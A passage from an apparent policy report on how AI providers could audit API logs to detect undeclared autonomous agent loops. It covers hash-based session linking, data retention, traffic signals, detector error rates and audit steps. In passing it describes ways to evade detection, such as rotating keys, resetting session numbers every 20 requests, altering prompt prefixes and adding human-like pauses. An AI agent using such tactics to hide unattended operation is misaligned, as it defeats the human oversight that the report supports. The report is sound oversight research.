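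Wang and colleagues linked requests into sessions using two conditions, but Anthropic has no reliable way to do this. One reason is that Wang and colleagues had traffic from a single coding product, while Anthropic was handling requests from every kind of harness its customers had written. Errors also have different consequences. In Wang and colleagues' live scheduler, a request that has lost part of its history looks like the start of a new session, which they call benign because the request had little stored computation to reuse anyway. But an auditor who wrongly joins several short sessions into a long one could accuse a customer of running an undeclared loop.

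Wang and colleagues also don't report checking their reconstructed sessions against sessions known by other means. Their method makes it plausible that an auditor could group well-behaved traffic into sessions, but it has no reported error rate. Anthropic's phrase "no reliable way" still fairly describes mixed traffic.

A provider could easily measure the error rate. Anthropic, for instance, could take Claude Code traffic, remove the session labels, run the matching and count how many links were correct. The result would be a best case, since other harnesses treat their histories differently. Running a dozen popular open-source harnesses in a laboratory, where the tester knows the true sessions, would give a more useful figure.

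Wang and colleagues consider it impractical for a router to compare each new request with stored records as it arrives, because the records grow with the number of active sessions. An auditor does not need live results and can run the comparison overnight.

### How chains break

The method assumes that the user ID is correct, the history stays unchanged and the earlier records still exist, but ordinary programs violate all three assumptions.

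A user in the Bailian trace may be one person or a whole organisation. A broad ID does limited damage, because forty employees soon have forty different histories. A narrow one does more. If an operator rotates its keys and the auditor searches one key at a time, each change of key cuts the chain, so the search should cover the whole customer account. The auditor cannot always fall back on network addresses either. Wang and colleagues report that enterprise customers at Bailian send their requests through global proxies that hide the source. (Linking across accounts is a harder problem, which a later section takes up.)

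The most common innocent cause of a broken chain is that some harnesses summarize long histories. If a harness does this after every 20 requests, a run of 60 unattended requests looks like three runs of 20, none of which exceeds the limit in the declaration rule.

An auditor can often repair this break. The Bailian trace labels the requests that ask for a summary, and the model's reply to such a request normally reappears near the start of the next request. If the log also holds a hash of each whole reply, the auditor can look for that reply at the top of a new chain. The 512-token blocks would not work for this, because the summary starts at a different point in the new request and the block boundaries no longer line up. A provider that offers summarising as an API feature, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes, could log the event.

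Smaller edits can disrupt matching just as much. Some harnesses delete old tool results to save space. Others put the current time at the top of the standing instructions, which changes the first hash in every request and prevents any match. An operator could do the same deliberately to avoid detection, but the provider would then have to reprocess the entire history for each request, so the operator would wait longer and lose any discount for repeated input. Hashing each message separately would make the log much more robust, because a new timestamp would change only one hash.

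An operator can also evade linking by pasting the whole history into a single message. Every request then appears to be the first in its session, so the position test fails, but the text still overlaps. An auditor who suspects this can drop the position test and link each request to the earlier one that shares the longest opening text with it.

When an agent starts sub-agents, its chain of requests becomes a tree. Wang and colleagues describe workflows in which an agent starts several sub-agents that share its context. Matching can find these branches, and the auditor can add up their requests, as the declaration rule requires. A sub-agent that starts with a short instruction and none of its parent's history is harder to link to its parent. The parent's tool call usually contains that instruction, so the auditor could link the two by matching a hash of it, provided the harness passed the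 instruction on word for word.

Missing records also break chains. The Bailian trace covers 10:00 to 12:00 on one day, so a session that started at 9:50 is missing its beginning, and a program that runs every three hours would appear at most once. A missing beginning can be detected, because a request at position 14 with no predecessor in the trace means that thirteen earlier requests probably existed.

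Records can be scattered as well as missing. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, studied four of Microsoft's workplace AI products. Sessions of its Deep Research agent used 4.5 serving endpoints on average, so the log of any one endpoint would contain only part of a session. Providers already record how much of each input they could reuse from storage, but a low figure does not reliably mark the start of a new session, because it may mean only that the request went to a different endpoint. In the study, the system reused 89% of the context when consecutive calls to the same model stayed on one endpoint, and 29% when the next call went to a different endpoint in the region.

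### The minimum log

An audit needs more detail than a bill provides, but not the full text of every request. The table lists the fields that would let an auditor reconstruct sessions and compare them with a declaration.

| Field | Use in the audit | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Duration of a session, pace, activity at night | Working patterns |
| Account and key | Limits the search for earlier requests | Who the customer is |
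| Block or message hashes | Links requests | No readable text, but can confirm a guess about it |
| Input and output token counts | Growth of the history; comparison with bills | Very little |
| Tools offered | Whether the program could change anything | Often the nature of the business |
| Tool calls made | What the model asked the harness to do | The type of action from the name; content from the details |
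| Trigger (tool result, user message or summary) | Length of each unattended run | Very little, once reduced to a label |

The Bailian trace has all of these except the two fields about tools. Arya and colleagues describe Microsoft's telemetry as containing times, models, token counts and session identifiers, but not users' messages or the models' answers. Those fields are enough to measure session length, but not to tell a program that searches documents from one that issues refunds.

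Hashes don't fully hide the text, because someone who already has a document can hash it and check whether the customer sent it. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, but the provider holds the key and still can. Storing hashes instead of text also saves a lot of space. A request of 100,000 tokens has 195 complete blocks, whose hashes take up about 6 kilobytes at 32 bytes each, compared with roughly 400 kilobytes for the text.

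The hardest choice is how much of each tool call to store. For the refund bot, the tool's name is enough, since "issue refund" describes the action. For the backup program, the name is something like "run command", and only the details distinguish printing a log from deleting an archive. A provider could classify each command as it arrives and store only the label "reads" or "changes". The auditor would then depend on the classifier, so the provider would have to publish the classifier's error rate.

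The last message in a request shows what triggered it. If that message is a tool result, the harness sent the request without waiting for a person. If it is formatted as a user message, a person may have typed it or a program may have generated it, so the log should record only the kind of message and leave investigators to determine who wrote it.

### How long the records last

The large providers delete the text of ordinary API traffic within about a month. Anthropic says in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless the customer uses a service with longer storage or has agreed other terms, or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier output, for up to 30 days by default. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention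 Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025) gave the same limit for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

These are all maximum periods. According to its developer documentation as of December 2026, Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for its Fable and Mythos models, for which it requires 30 days of retention. An auditor can therefore expect a month of text for the most capable models and perhaps none for the cheaper ones, although a cheaper model is capable enough to run a backup script.

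Even with a full 30 days of records, an audit at the end of a quarter would miss about two thirds of the period. The provider could avoid this by matching requests every week and keeping only the results, such as the length of each session, its longest unattended run and the names of its tools. It would also have to carry over the hashes of unfinished sessions, or their chains would break at the end of each week.

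Agents that the provider already knows about leave records that last much longer than those of a home-made loop on the ordinary API, whose text is kept for a month at most. Some organisations can retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions on their employees' machines through a compliance interface, and Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default.

Zero data retention removes prompts and replies, including the tool descriptions, tool calls and history they contain, but leaves the account and billing records. Under these contracts, Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers and, according to its documentation, may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. The classifiers detect usage policy violations, so a harmless agent loop would normally not be flagged.

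A thin log might be compatible with such contracts. For example, when a customer uses Anthropic's cache diagnostics, Anthropic briefly keeps a fingerprint made of hashes and token-count estimates and compares it with the next request. This is close to the linking method described above, and Anthropic treats it as eligible for zero data retention because the tool doesn't store prompts or outputs. Customers would still have to agree to the fingerprints being kept for much longer, such as three months.

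Providers have begun looking for ways to examine several interactions together without holding the text themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing safety systems for zero-data-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately, but some serious risks are visible only across several. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, would look for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI would receive only the type and severity of an alert. When it previewed the system in August 2026, OpenAI was testing it with early customers and planned to start the rollout in September.

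Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day requirement, but Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to phase in from autumn 2026, let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

Either system could in principle count unattended requests and report only the total. But with customer-held storage, the party under audit controls the evidence, so an auditor would need some assurance that the customer could not alter or delete it. The provider could, for example, keep a running hash of the customer's log.

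### Session identifiers from the operator

Alternatively, operators could label each request with a session number, and perhaps an agent number. The harness can track when a session begins, when it writes a summary and when it starts a sub-agent, so truthful labels would solve most of the problems above.

In its Managed Agents service, Anthropic maintains each session as an object and normally keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it, so no one has to infer which requests belong together. But operators choose whether to use such services, and one running an undeclared loop can use the ordinary stateless API instead.

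Wang and colleagues consider a universal session identifier impractical because agents send requests through many different harnesses, which would have to agree on a protocol. This is a good argument against waiting for voluntary adoption, but a weaker one against a provider requiring the identifier, since providers already reject requests without a valid key. Most harnesses would need only a small change, although the provider would have to give long notice to avoid breaking its customers' older programs.

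Even honest operators would leave some requests without a valid session identifier. Of the 104 million calls that Arya and colleagues collected from Microsoft's Enterprise Chat, only 75.22 million had one, so 28% could not be assigned to any session. In Microsoft's Deep Research agent, almost every call had a valid identifier. Microsoft was studying its own products and had no apparent reason to hide anything. A missing identifier is therefore poor evidence of evasion, at least until the provider starts rejecting requests without one.

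A false session number is the more serious problem. An operator with a session of 410 requests could change the session number after every 20 requests and report 21 short sessions, all within the limit.

Watermarks for agents can also depend on trustworthy identifiers. Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, hide a pattern in an agent's choices so that its owner can later show that a log came from that agent. They tie the pattern to a session identifier to stop observers from learning it and forging new logs. In a test with 50 forgeries, between 9 and 41 passed when the pattern did not depend on a session identifier, and one passed when it depended on a fresh one. But the scheme assumes that the identifier is fresh and authentic, for example because the verifier or the gateway that starts the session issued and recorded it.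 If the identifier is missing, the verifier gives no verdict. If someone substitutes another valid identifier, the verifier treats the log as coming from a different session.

A provider could follow this design and issue the session numbers itself, so that operators couldn't invent them, but a harness could still get a new number every 20 requests. Because the API is stateless, request 21 would still repeat the earlier text under its new number, and the auditor could link the two sessions by matching hashes. To avoid this, the operator would have to summarise or alter the history each time, which would cost money or make the work worse.

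The provider could therefore rely on the labels for most traffic and use hash matching to check a sample of them. A person who reopens yesterday's conversation in a new window may produce a mismatch, so a mismatch would not prove dishonesty. Mismatches after every twentieth request from one account, all night, would be much harder to explain as ordinary use.

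## Telling an agent loop from chat and ordinary automation

After grouping requests into sessions, an auditor has to work out whether an agent, a person or a batch job produced each session. An agent harness returns tool results within seconds and can continue for hundreds of requests. A person takes longer because they have to read each reply and type the next message, and a batch job usually sends one request per item. These differences are measurable in the logs, but most of the measurements come from coding agents, and agents with narrower jobs look much more like chat.

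### Five studies of real traffic

The most useful figures come from engineers who studied agents' traffic to learn how to serve models more efficiently. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released records of their own daily work with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in *TraceLab*. *The Storage View of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) compares those records with ten other traces, including chat, document search and customer service. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a day of traffic from three agents in commercial use. The Alibaba study by Wang and colleagues and the Microsoft study by Arya and colleagues also measured how their agents behaved.

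| Study | Source of the traffic | Size | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | 4,265 sessions, 357,161 requests, 43 developers | The researchers' own work; coding only |
| Wang and colleagues | Two Alibaba clusters serving one coding subscription | Two hours on 29 May 2026, with thousands of processors per cluster | One product at peak time; sessions inferred afterwards |
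| Arya and colleagues | Four Microsoft 365 products, summer 2026 | Over 121 million requests | One company; reuse depends on its storage and routing |
| Chen and colleagues | 11 public and production traces | From 50 sessions to 838,000 per trace | Several are benchmarks; periods range from hours to 13 months |
| Chang and colleagues | A coding agent, a search agent and an assistant similar to the agent OpenClaw | 178,799 sessions in 24 hours | One day; timing details for the coding agent only |

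All five include coding agents, and two cover nothing else.

### Requests per session

Long tasks produce long sessions because every tool call leads to another request. The table gives Chen and colleagues' counts for eight of their workloads. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the customer-service and bug-fixing figures come from benchmarks.

| Workload | Average requests per session | Median | 99th percentile |
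|---|---|---|---|
| Business API at Alibaba | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba coding traffic, two-hour trace | 1.6 | 1 | 9 |
| WildChat | 2.3 | 1 | 14 |
| Customer service, airline | 11.4 | 10 | 50 |
| Customer service, retail | 11.9 | 11 | 51 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 16.3 | 13 | 105 |
| Bug fixing (SWE-bench) | 46.8 | 38 | 159 |
| TraceLab | 83.4 | 17 | 1,162 |

A few enormous sessions inflate the TraceLab average, so it is a poor guide to a typical coding session. Still, TraceLab's figures of 101 tool calls per session and 11 per user prompt are close to those from a larger collection. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who opted in to logging, and its totals work out at roughly 110 tool calls per session and nine per prompt.

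Customer-service agents are much harder to separate from chat. A typical airline session has 10 requests, and about 1% of WildChat's 838,000 conversations have 14 or more. That is more than 8,000 conversations longer than the typical airline session. Conversely, an auditor who expected all coding products to resemble TraceLab would overlook the coding traffic with 1.6 requests per session.

Session length also counts user messages, so a talkative user can produce a long session with no loop in it. The length of each unattended run is a better measure. In TraceLab, the median run contained one request that returned a tool result. The 90th percentile was 20 and the 99th was 86. With the opening request included, about one run in ten exceeded the limit of 20 in the declaration rule proposed earlier.

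These counts probably overstate how often the developers left their agents alone. Zhu and colleagues start a new run when the user sends a message, so clicking "approve" does not start one. They also note that if a user types something while the agent is working, the harness sends it with the next tool result, and the request counts as tool-triggered. A developer who watched closely and corrected the agent halfway through could therefore look the same in the data as one who had left it alone.

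### Prefix reuse

Requests in an agent loop repeat more earlier text than requests in a chat do, because each step adds little to an already long history. In the two Alibaba clusters, Wang and colleagues found that over 80% of the input repeated text from earlier requests, compared with 54–62% in earlier measurements of chat. They assumed unlimited storage, so their figure measures how much text overlapped, not how much work Alibaba saved. In TraceLab, which uses the providers' own accounting of what they reused, the share was 95.7%. It was 97.5% for requests that returned a tool result and 84.4% for requests that began with a user's message, because people often took so long to reply that the provider had discarded the stored work.

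Used alone, though, this measure can rank chat and ordinary automation above an agent. Chen and colleagues calculate that reuse could reach 74% in WildChat and 61% in the business API trace, where no request continues an earlier one. It could reach only 20% for Open Deep Research, an agent in which a supervisor hands subtopics to several researchers working in parallel. Requests from a batch job can score highly because they all begin with the same standing instructions. The research agent scores low because it spreads an average of 39.5 requests per task over about 33 separate histories, most of which consist of a single request. An auditor who linked requests by matching text would therefore mistake one long task for about 33 short sessions. Chen and colleagues ran only 50 tasks, on a small model with reduced limits, so a full-scale version might produce longer histories.

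Counting only the text that a request repeats from its own session helps separate agents from ordinary automation, because the business API traffic scores zero on that measure. In the Alibaba clusters, about 67% of the reuse came from earlier in the same session, and another 18–20% came from instructions that many sessions shared. But the measure doesn't separate agents from chat, because most of the repetition in WildChat also comes from the conversation's own history.

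Microsoft's data seem to show a much wider difference, with reuse of 80% in its Deep Research agent and 27% in Enterprise Chat. However, 64% of Enterprise Chat requests went to a different model from the one before, and one model cannot use another's stored computation. Some of the difference may therefore come from Microsoft's routing rather than from how people used the two products.

Storage times cause a similar problem for anyone who relies on billing records. Chang and colleagues studied a coding agent on a service that discarded stored work after five minutes without use, and 59.4% of the agent's sessions lost stored work at least once. On such a service, a loop that ran every ten minutes could resend its entire history each time, and the bill would show no reuse. Comparing hashes of the text would still reveal the repetition.

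### Gaps between requests

After a tool call, the harness runs the command and sends the result at once. In TraceLab, the median tool call took 0.3 seconds, and 90% finished within 13.6 seconds. The median wait for a person to reply was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. An auditor could therefore classify most gaps between requests correctly from their length alone.

The median gap across a whole product is much less informative. In Arya and colleagues' data, it was 8.4 seconds in Deep Research and 7.9 seconds in Enterprise Chat. These are close because Enterprise Chat also uses tools, and most of its gaps fall inside short loops it runs to answer a question. The products differ in how often they wait for a person. Gaps before a new user message made up 7.0% of gaps in Deep Research and 27.4% in Enterprise Chat, and their median was over two minutes in both products.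 An auditor should therefore measure the share of long gaps in a session and ignore the median.

A long gap does not prove that a person was thinking. About 4% of the tool calls in TraceLab took more than a minute, and a slow test or installation can easily take that long. Chang and colleagues found that the median session of their coding agent was active for 20% of its lifetime, and that most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. The agent was sometimes waiting for a follow-up instruction and sometimes for a sub-agent to finish. An operator who wanted an agent to look human could also add random pauses, and the only drawback would be the added time.

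Approvals are even harder to detect from timing. Codex records both how long a command ran and how long the whole tool call took. The difference was 0.13 seconds at the median and 10 seconds at the 99th percentile, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the long delays come from commands that needed approval. A provider that sees only requests cannot make this comparison, because a ten-second gap could come from a command that ran for ten seconds or from a one-second command that a person took nine seconds to approve.

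### Long history, short addition, short reply

Most steps in an agent loop are small, adding one tool result and producing one command. The median request in TraceLab repeated about 119,000 tokens, added 875 and produced a reply of 214. In one session that Chang and colleagues examined, the model processed 166,721 tokens at step 261 to write 151. Asking a chatbot for an essay produces nearly the opposite pattern, with a short question and a long answer.

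In workplace products, input makes up almost the same share of tokens for agents and chat. It was 98% in Microsoft's Deep Research and 99% in Enterprise Chat, so a rule based on this share would rank the chat product as slightly more agent-like. Asking a brief question about a long contract also produces a huge input and a short reply, with no agent loop.

Growth within a session is more informative than the ratio. The median Deep Research request contained 9,764 tokens at the start of a session and 68,118 by the thirtieth request. But in 90.9% of the sessions with more than one request, the input shrank at least once, typically to about a quarter of its previous length. The records do not show why, but the harness may have summarised the history or passed a small subtask to another model. An auditor who required steady growth would miss most of the agent sessions in this trace.

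This signal also needs time to develop, so an auditor relying on it would miss a run as short as the four-request backup program.

### Triggers and tools

None of these measurements depends on what the requests are for. The trigger comes closer to the definition of an agent loop, because a tool result at the end of a request means that a harness carried out or faked an action and reported the result. In Microsoft's Deep Research, 89.3% of requests had no new user message, compared with 59.9% in Enterprise Chat, so even a product with "chat" in its name can make most of its requests without one. The number of requests per user message separates the two products more clearly, at 9.4 for Deep Research and 2.5 for Enterprise Chat.

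The event that starts a session is also informative. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of sessions by GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, which works on code stored on GitHub. People started most of the sessions, for instance by mentioning the agent in a comment (29.5%) or assigning it an issue to fix (18.0%). Failed automated workflows started 1.9%, and security, quality or coverage alerts started 0.3%. Another 10.8% came through GitHub's API, its chat product or outside services such as Slack, a category that includes requests from both people and programs. GitHub has these records because it runs the agent. A model provider would see only the opening message, which either a person or a program could have written.

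The document-search assistant and the refund bot might send the same number of requests per question, with the same timing and the same growth in length, so only the list of tools would distinguish them. The tool list is therefore more useful for applying the declaration rule than any measurement of timing or length, unless a tool is as general as "run command", in which case the auditor has to read the actual commands.

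### Anthropic's ratings of 998,481 tool calls

Even a complete list of tools does not show whether a person is directing the work. Someone has to read the requests, or have a model read them, to find out. Anthropic's February 2026 study shows how a provider might do this at scale.

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude scored each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 based on its context, including the standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant that the action could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy meant that it was operating independently. Claude also judged whether the agent had safeguards, whether a human was involved and whether the action was reversible,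 and could answer that there was too little context to tell.

Anthropic did not write criteria for each score and relied on Claude's general judgement, so that Claude could consider factors nobody had anticipated. As a result, Anthropic considers the scores useful for comparing actions but not as absolute measurements. A regulator could not sensibly write "autonomy above 7" into a rule, because a different model, or the same model with a different prompt, might give the same action a different score.

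Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged their scores. Several of the most autonomous clusters were rather dull:

- Routine checks on the health of a system scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.
- Watching an inbox and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7.
- Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 and 2.2.
- Retrieving patients' medical records for a user scored only 3.2 for autonomy but 4.4 for risk.

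A duty to declare autonomous loops would cover many harmless ones but miss some of the riskier actions, because those come from tools that a person is directing closely.

Claude's classifications also produced the reassuring figures quoted earlier: 80% of calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8%, about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible.

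The 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it found no involvement. If one in ten of its positive answers were wrong, for example, the true share would be about 66%. Anthropic also treats the 80% as an upper bound on direct human oversight. People were less involved in complex tasks, which matter most to an auditor. Claude found human involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

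The requests do not show whether a person later reviewed an action, or whether the action was real or simulated. A stock exchange and a test program imitating one can both return "order filled". The riskiest cluster consisted of attempts to plant hidden code that steals access keys, disguised as normal development work, and Anthropic believes that many of these attempts were evaluations. Some of the 8,000 irreversible actions may likewise have had no real effect.

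The method would need changes before an auditor could use it. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out clusters with too few customers or too few distinct tool calls, so one operator's unusual loop would not appear in the results. An audit would have to run the classifier on individual accounts, which is far more intrusive. Anthropic also could not inspect customers' data by hand because of privacy limits, and it validated the classifier on internal data where it could. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often Claude misclassified customers' more varied traffic. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, so the study, though broad, provides much less evidence about agents in law or finance.

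### Common false alarms

*Scheduled batch jobs* produce the steady overnight traffic that people often associate with agents. The business API trace contains 173,000 requests in two hours, about 24 per second, but Chen and colleagues found no session with more than one request, so this heavy automated traffic showed no sign of a loop. Repeated content is no better as evidence, because popular questions can produce the same repetition as a program on a timer. In Chang and colleagues' search agent, 27% of the distinct queries recurred and accounted for 67% of all searches, although the traffic came from more than 141,000 separate sessions.

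A nightly job can start an agent loop for each invoice, with tools for looking up suppliers and making payments. The schedule alone would not distinguish this job from one that sends each document to a model once.

*Test suites* are harder to classify because they run real agent loops. For their laboratory experiments, Chang and colleagues gave agents 4,641 tasks, which produced 64,924 model requests and 118,274 tool calls. A provider looking at its share of that traffic would have correctly concluded that an operator was running unattended agents for long periods, although the agents were working in test environments. The same task starting dozens of times, or public benchmark questions in the opening message, would suggest testing, but the auditor has to read the requests to find these clues. The proposed declaration rule would still cover a test that ran for more than 20 unattended requests.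 Regulators might want to exempt tests on disposable machines, but careless operators could then claim that their agents were only tests.

*Many users behind one key* can together send requests at a machine's pace. If 400 employees each send one request every ten minutes, the key receives 40 requests a minute, or one every 1.5 seconds, which is faster than any individual works. Once the auditor separates the sessions, each shows gaps of about ten minutes, and the traffic no longer looks like a loop. This is the easiest false alarm to clear up, as long as the sessions can be reconstructed.

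*Loops whose output a person reviews later* look unattended while they run. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) describes how the cloud agent opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and first works by itself. People may then comment on the result and send the agent back to work. During that first stretch, the provider's log would contain a long series of tool results with no human input, even if engineers later examined every line. Whether that review exempts the operator depends on the rule. The version proposed earlier requires approval before the action, so the operator would have to declare a long run, but could reasonably cite the review when explaining why the risk was low.

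Suppose the drafting firm's third key has 40 sessions of 410 requests each. Every session begins with one opening message, followed by 409 tool results, seconds apart. The triggers would then show that the program is a loop far over the limit of 20, and its tools for running commands and sending email would show that it could change things outside itself. If the opening messages are identical and arrive on the hour, a person probably did not type them. Even together, these signals would not show whether anyone approved the commands or whether the emails ever left a test machine.

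The table sets out the signals, starting with those that reveal least about the customer.

| Signal | What it shows | Commonest false alarm | Does the auditor need to read content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High volume, day and night | A program is probably sending the requests | Batch job, or many users behind one key | No |
| Many requests per session | A long task or a long conversation | A talkative user | No, message counts or hashes are enough |
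| High prefix reuse within a session | Each request extends an earlier one | Ordinary chat | No, hashes are enough |
| Few gaps of human length | A program sends most of the follow-up requests | Chat product that runs several searches per question | No |
| Long history, short addition, short reply | The model may be taking small steps in a long task | Short questions about a long document | No |
| Long runs of tool results | A loop is running without new messages from a user | Agent whose user approves each action | No, if the log labels the trigger |
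| Tools that can change things | What the loop would be able to do | Harness that lists tools it never uses | Only tool names and descriptions |
| Tool calls | What the model asked the harness to do | Test suite with simulated tools | Names always, details often |
| A model's rating of autonomy and human involvement | Whether a person seems to be steering | Work that a person reviews outside the log | Yes, the whole request |

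## From a flagged account to a confirmed finding

A provider could build these signals into a detector that flags any account whose traffic resembles an undeclared loop. How often the flags would be right depends on the detector's accuracy and on what share of customers are breaking the rule. If offenders are rare, even a good detector will flag more innocent customers than guilty ones.

### Why most flags may be wrong

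Suppose a provider has 200,000 customers, and 1% of them, or 2,000, run undeclared autonomous agents. Its detector flags 90% of these offenders and wrongly flags 2% of the other 198,000 customers. That makes 1,800 correct flags and 3,960 wrong ones. Only 31% of the flags are correct, despite the low error rate, because innocent customers outnumber offenders 99 to 1.

Let *p* be the share of customers who run undeclared loops, *s* the share of those customers whom the detector flags, and *f* the share of all other customers whom it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). *s* is 90% throughout the table.

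| Customers with undeclared loops | Innocent customers flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,800 | 3,960 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1,800 | 396 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 180 | 3,996 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 180 | 400 | 31% |

Cutting wrong flags to a tenth raises the share of flags that are correct far more than catching the last few offenders does. If the detector caught all 2,000 offenders but still flagged 2% of innocent customers, only 34% of its flags would be correct. If a stricter detector caught 60% of offenders and flagged 0.2% of innocent customers, 75% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 800 offenders, compared with 200 for the original detector.

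All these rates are invented. Nobody can know the real share of offenders until a rule exists and someone audits against it.

Wrong flags also accumulate. If the detector ran every month and its errors were independent, a 2% monthly rate would flag about 22% of innocent customers at least once within a year, compared with 2.4% at a monthly rate of 0.2%. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a customer whose staff approve every action outside the provider's view would probably set off the detector month after month. The provider should therefore record why it cleared an account and hold back further flags until the traffic changes.

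Providers already ban accounts on a scale that leaves little room for individual review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation and don't count loops separately. If one in a thousand of the 2026 bans was a mistake, 11,400 accounts wrongly lost access.

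### How many accounts a random audit needs

A detector can only find the kinds of loop it was built to recognise. An auditor who inspects a random sample of customers can also find other kinds, and can estimate how common violations are.

If a share *p* of customers are violators, the chance that a random sample of *n* customers contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this has to fall to 5%, which gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*). The sample therefore needs 299 customers if 1% are violators and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

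The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every violator in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a share *q* of them, *pq* replaces *p* and the sample has to grow.

| Violators whom an inspection recognises | Sample needed at 1% | Sample needed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 299 | 2,995 |
| 70% | 427 | 4,279 |
| Half | 598 | 5,990 |

An inspection that relied on request logs alone could easily sit in the bottom row, because it would miss many short loops.

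Wrong accusations are a greater danger in a random audit than in a targeted one. If 0.1% of customers are violators, an auditor can expect about three in a random sample of 2,995. If the auditor wrongly found violations by one in 500 innocent customers, the audit would produce about six false findings, twice the number of real ones.

A clean result also doesn't rule out violators. An auditor who inspects 299 accounts without error and finds no violations can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of customers are violators. If there are 200,000 customers, almost 2,000 could still be violators.

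Checking what the detector missed also takes a large sample. In the first example, 200 of the 194,240 unflagged customers were offenders, or about one in 970. The auditor would have to inspect some 2,900 unflagged customers for a 95% chance of finding at least one offender. The provider's staff could instead run their own loops under ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the detector flags, which would take much less work. With 300 such loops, they could measure a 90% detection rate to within about three percentage points, but only for the kinds of loop they had thought to build.

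A sample that gives every customer an equal chance of selection will consist mostly of small customers. An auditor who cares more about large loops could select accounts with probability proportional to their traffic. *p* is then the share of traffic from violators' accounts, which may be much higher than violators' share of customers.

### Follow-up in order of intrusiveness

Even a flag with an 82% chance of being right is a poor reason to cut off a business, so the auditor needs more evidence. It makes sense to start with requests that take the operator little effort and disclose little information, and to stop as soon as the suspicion is cleared up.

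Microsoft describes a similar process for ordinary abuse of its Azure OpenAI service. Employees review suspected abuse, and the company emails the customer if they confirm it. Unless the abuse is severe or recurring, the customer typically has a chance to explain or correct it before Microsoft suspends the account. Some customers have an approved exemption from human review, and an audit of their loops would have to rely on what the operator could show.

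| Step | What the auditor asks for | What would confirm the suspicion | What would clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated query | A standard answer about one key and one period | The operator admits to a loop it should have declared | A declaration on file under another account covers the loop |
| Operator's explanation | An account of the program from a named employee | The employee describes a loop that the rule covers | The program falls outside the rule, and the logs agree |
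| Harness code and scheduler settings | The loop, its limits and whatever starts it | The settings allow changes without approval, or more than 20 requests without human input | The code requires approval for every change and stops at 20 requests without input |
| Approval logs | Who approved which action, and when | Actions with no approval, or approvals too quick to be real | An authorised person approved each change before it happened |
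| Supervised inspection | A demonstration on the operator's own system | The program acts although nobody has approved | The program stops and waits |

The provider should preserve the relevant records before it first contacts the operator. Otherwise, it may delete the text of the requests within a month, and the operator may take longer than that to answer.

The provider sends an *automated query* to the contact on the account, listing the key, the dates, the longest unattended run and the tools available. It asks the operator to file a declaration or choose an explanation, such as a batch job, a test, a product with many users or a stolen key. Nobody at the provider has to read the account's requests for this step. Many operators will have forgotten to declare, and a late declaration can settle those cases. A missing reply is weak evidence, because notices often go to an address that nobody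 reads.

Suppose the drafting firm replies that the unexplained traffic on its third key, which comes with a tool for sending email, is a test.

A named engineer then has to give the *operator's explanation*: what the program does, who runs it and since when. The auditor can compare this with records the provider already holds. If the engineer says that testing ended in March but the key was still sending 16,400 requests a day in April, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If the dates fit and the emails all go to dummy addresses, the explanation is plausible. A plausible explanation would not excuse the firm, since the rule also covers long tests, but it would make the lapse much less serious.

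These two steps could remove most of the wrong flags. Suppose together they clear 90% of the innocent customers in the first example, and also 10% of the offenders, who have found a convincing excuse. Of the 5,760 flagged accounts, 2,016 would remain, and 80% of those would be offenders. This works only if the explanations add new information. Running a second detector on the same timing data would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

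The *harness code* is the most direct evidence of a loop, because the rule depends on what the program's settings permit. The auditor looks for the lines that carry out the model's tool calls and return the results, for any step that waits for approval, and for a limit on the number of requests. The *scheduler settings* show whether a person or a schedule starts the program. If the firm's scheduler starts it on the hour and the code contains no approval step, that is almost enough to confirm the finding.

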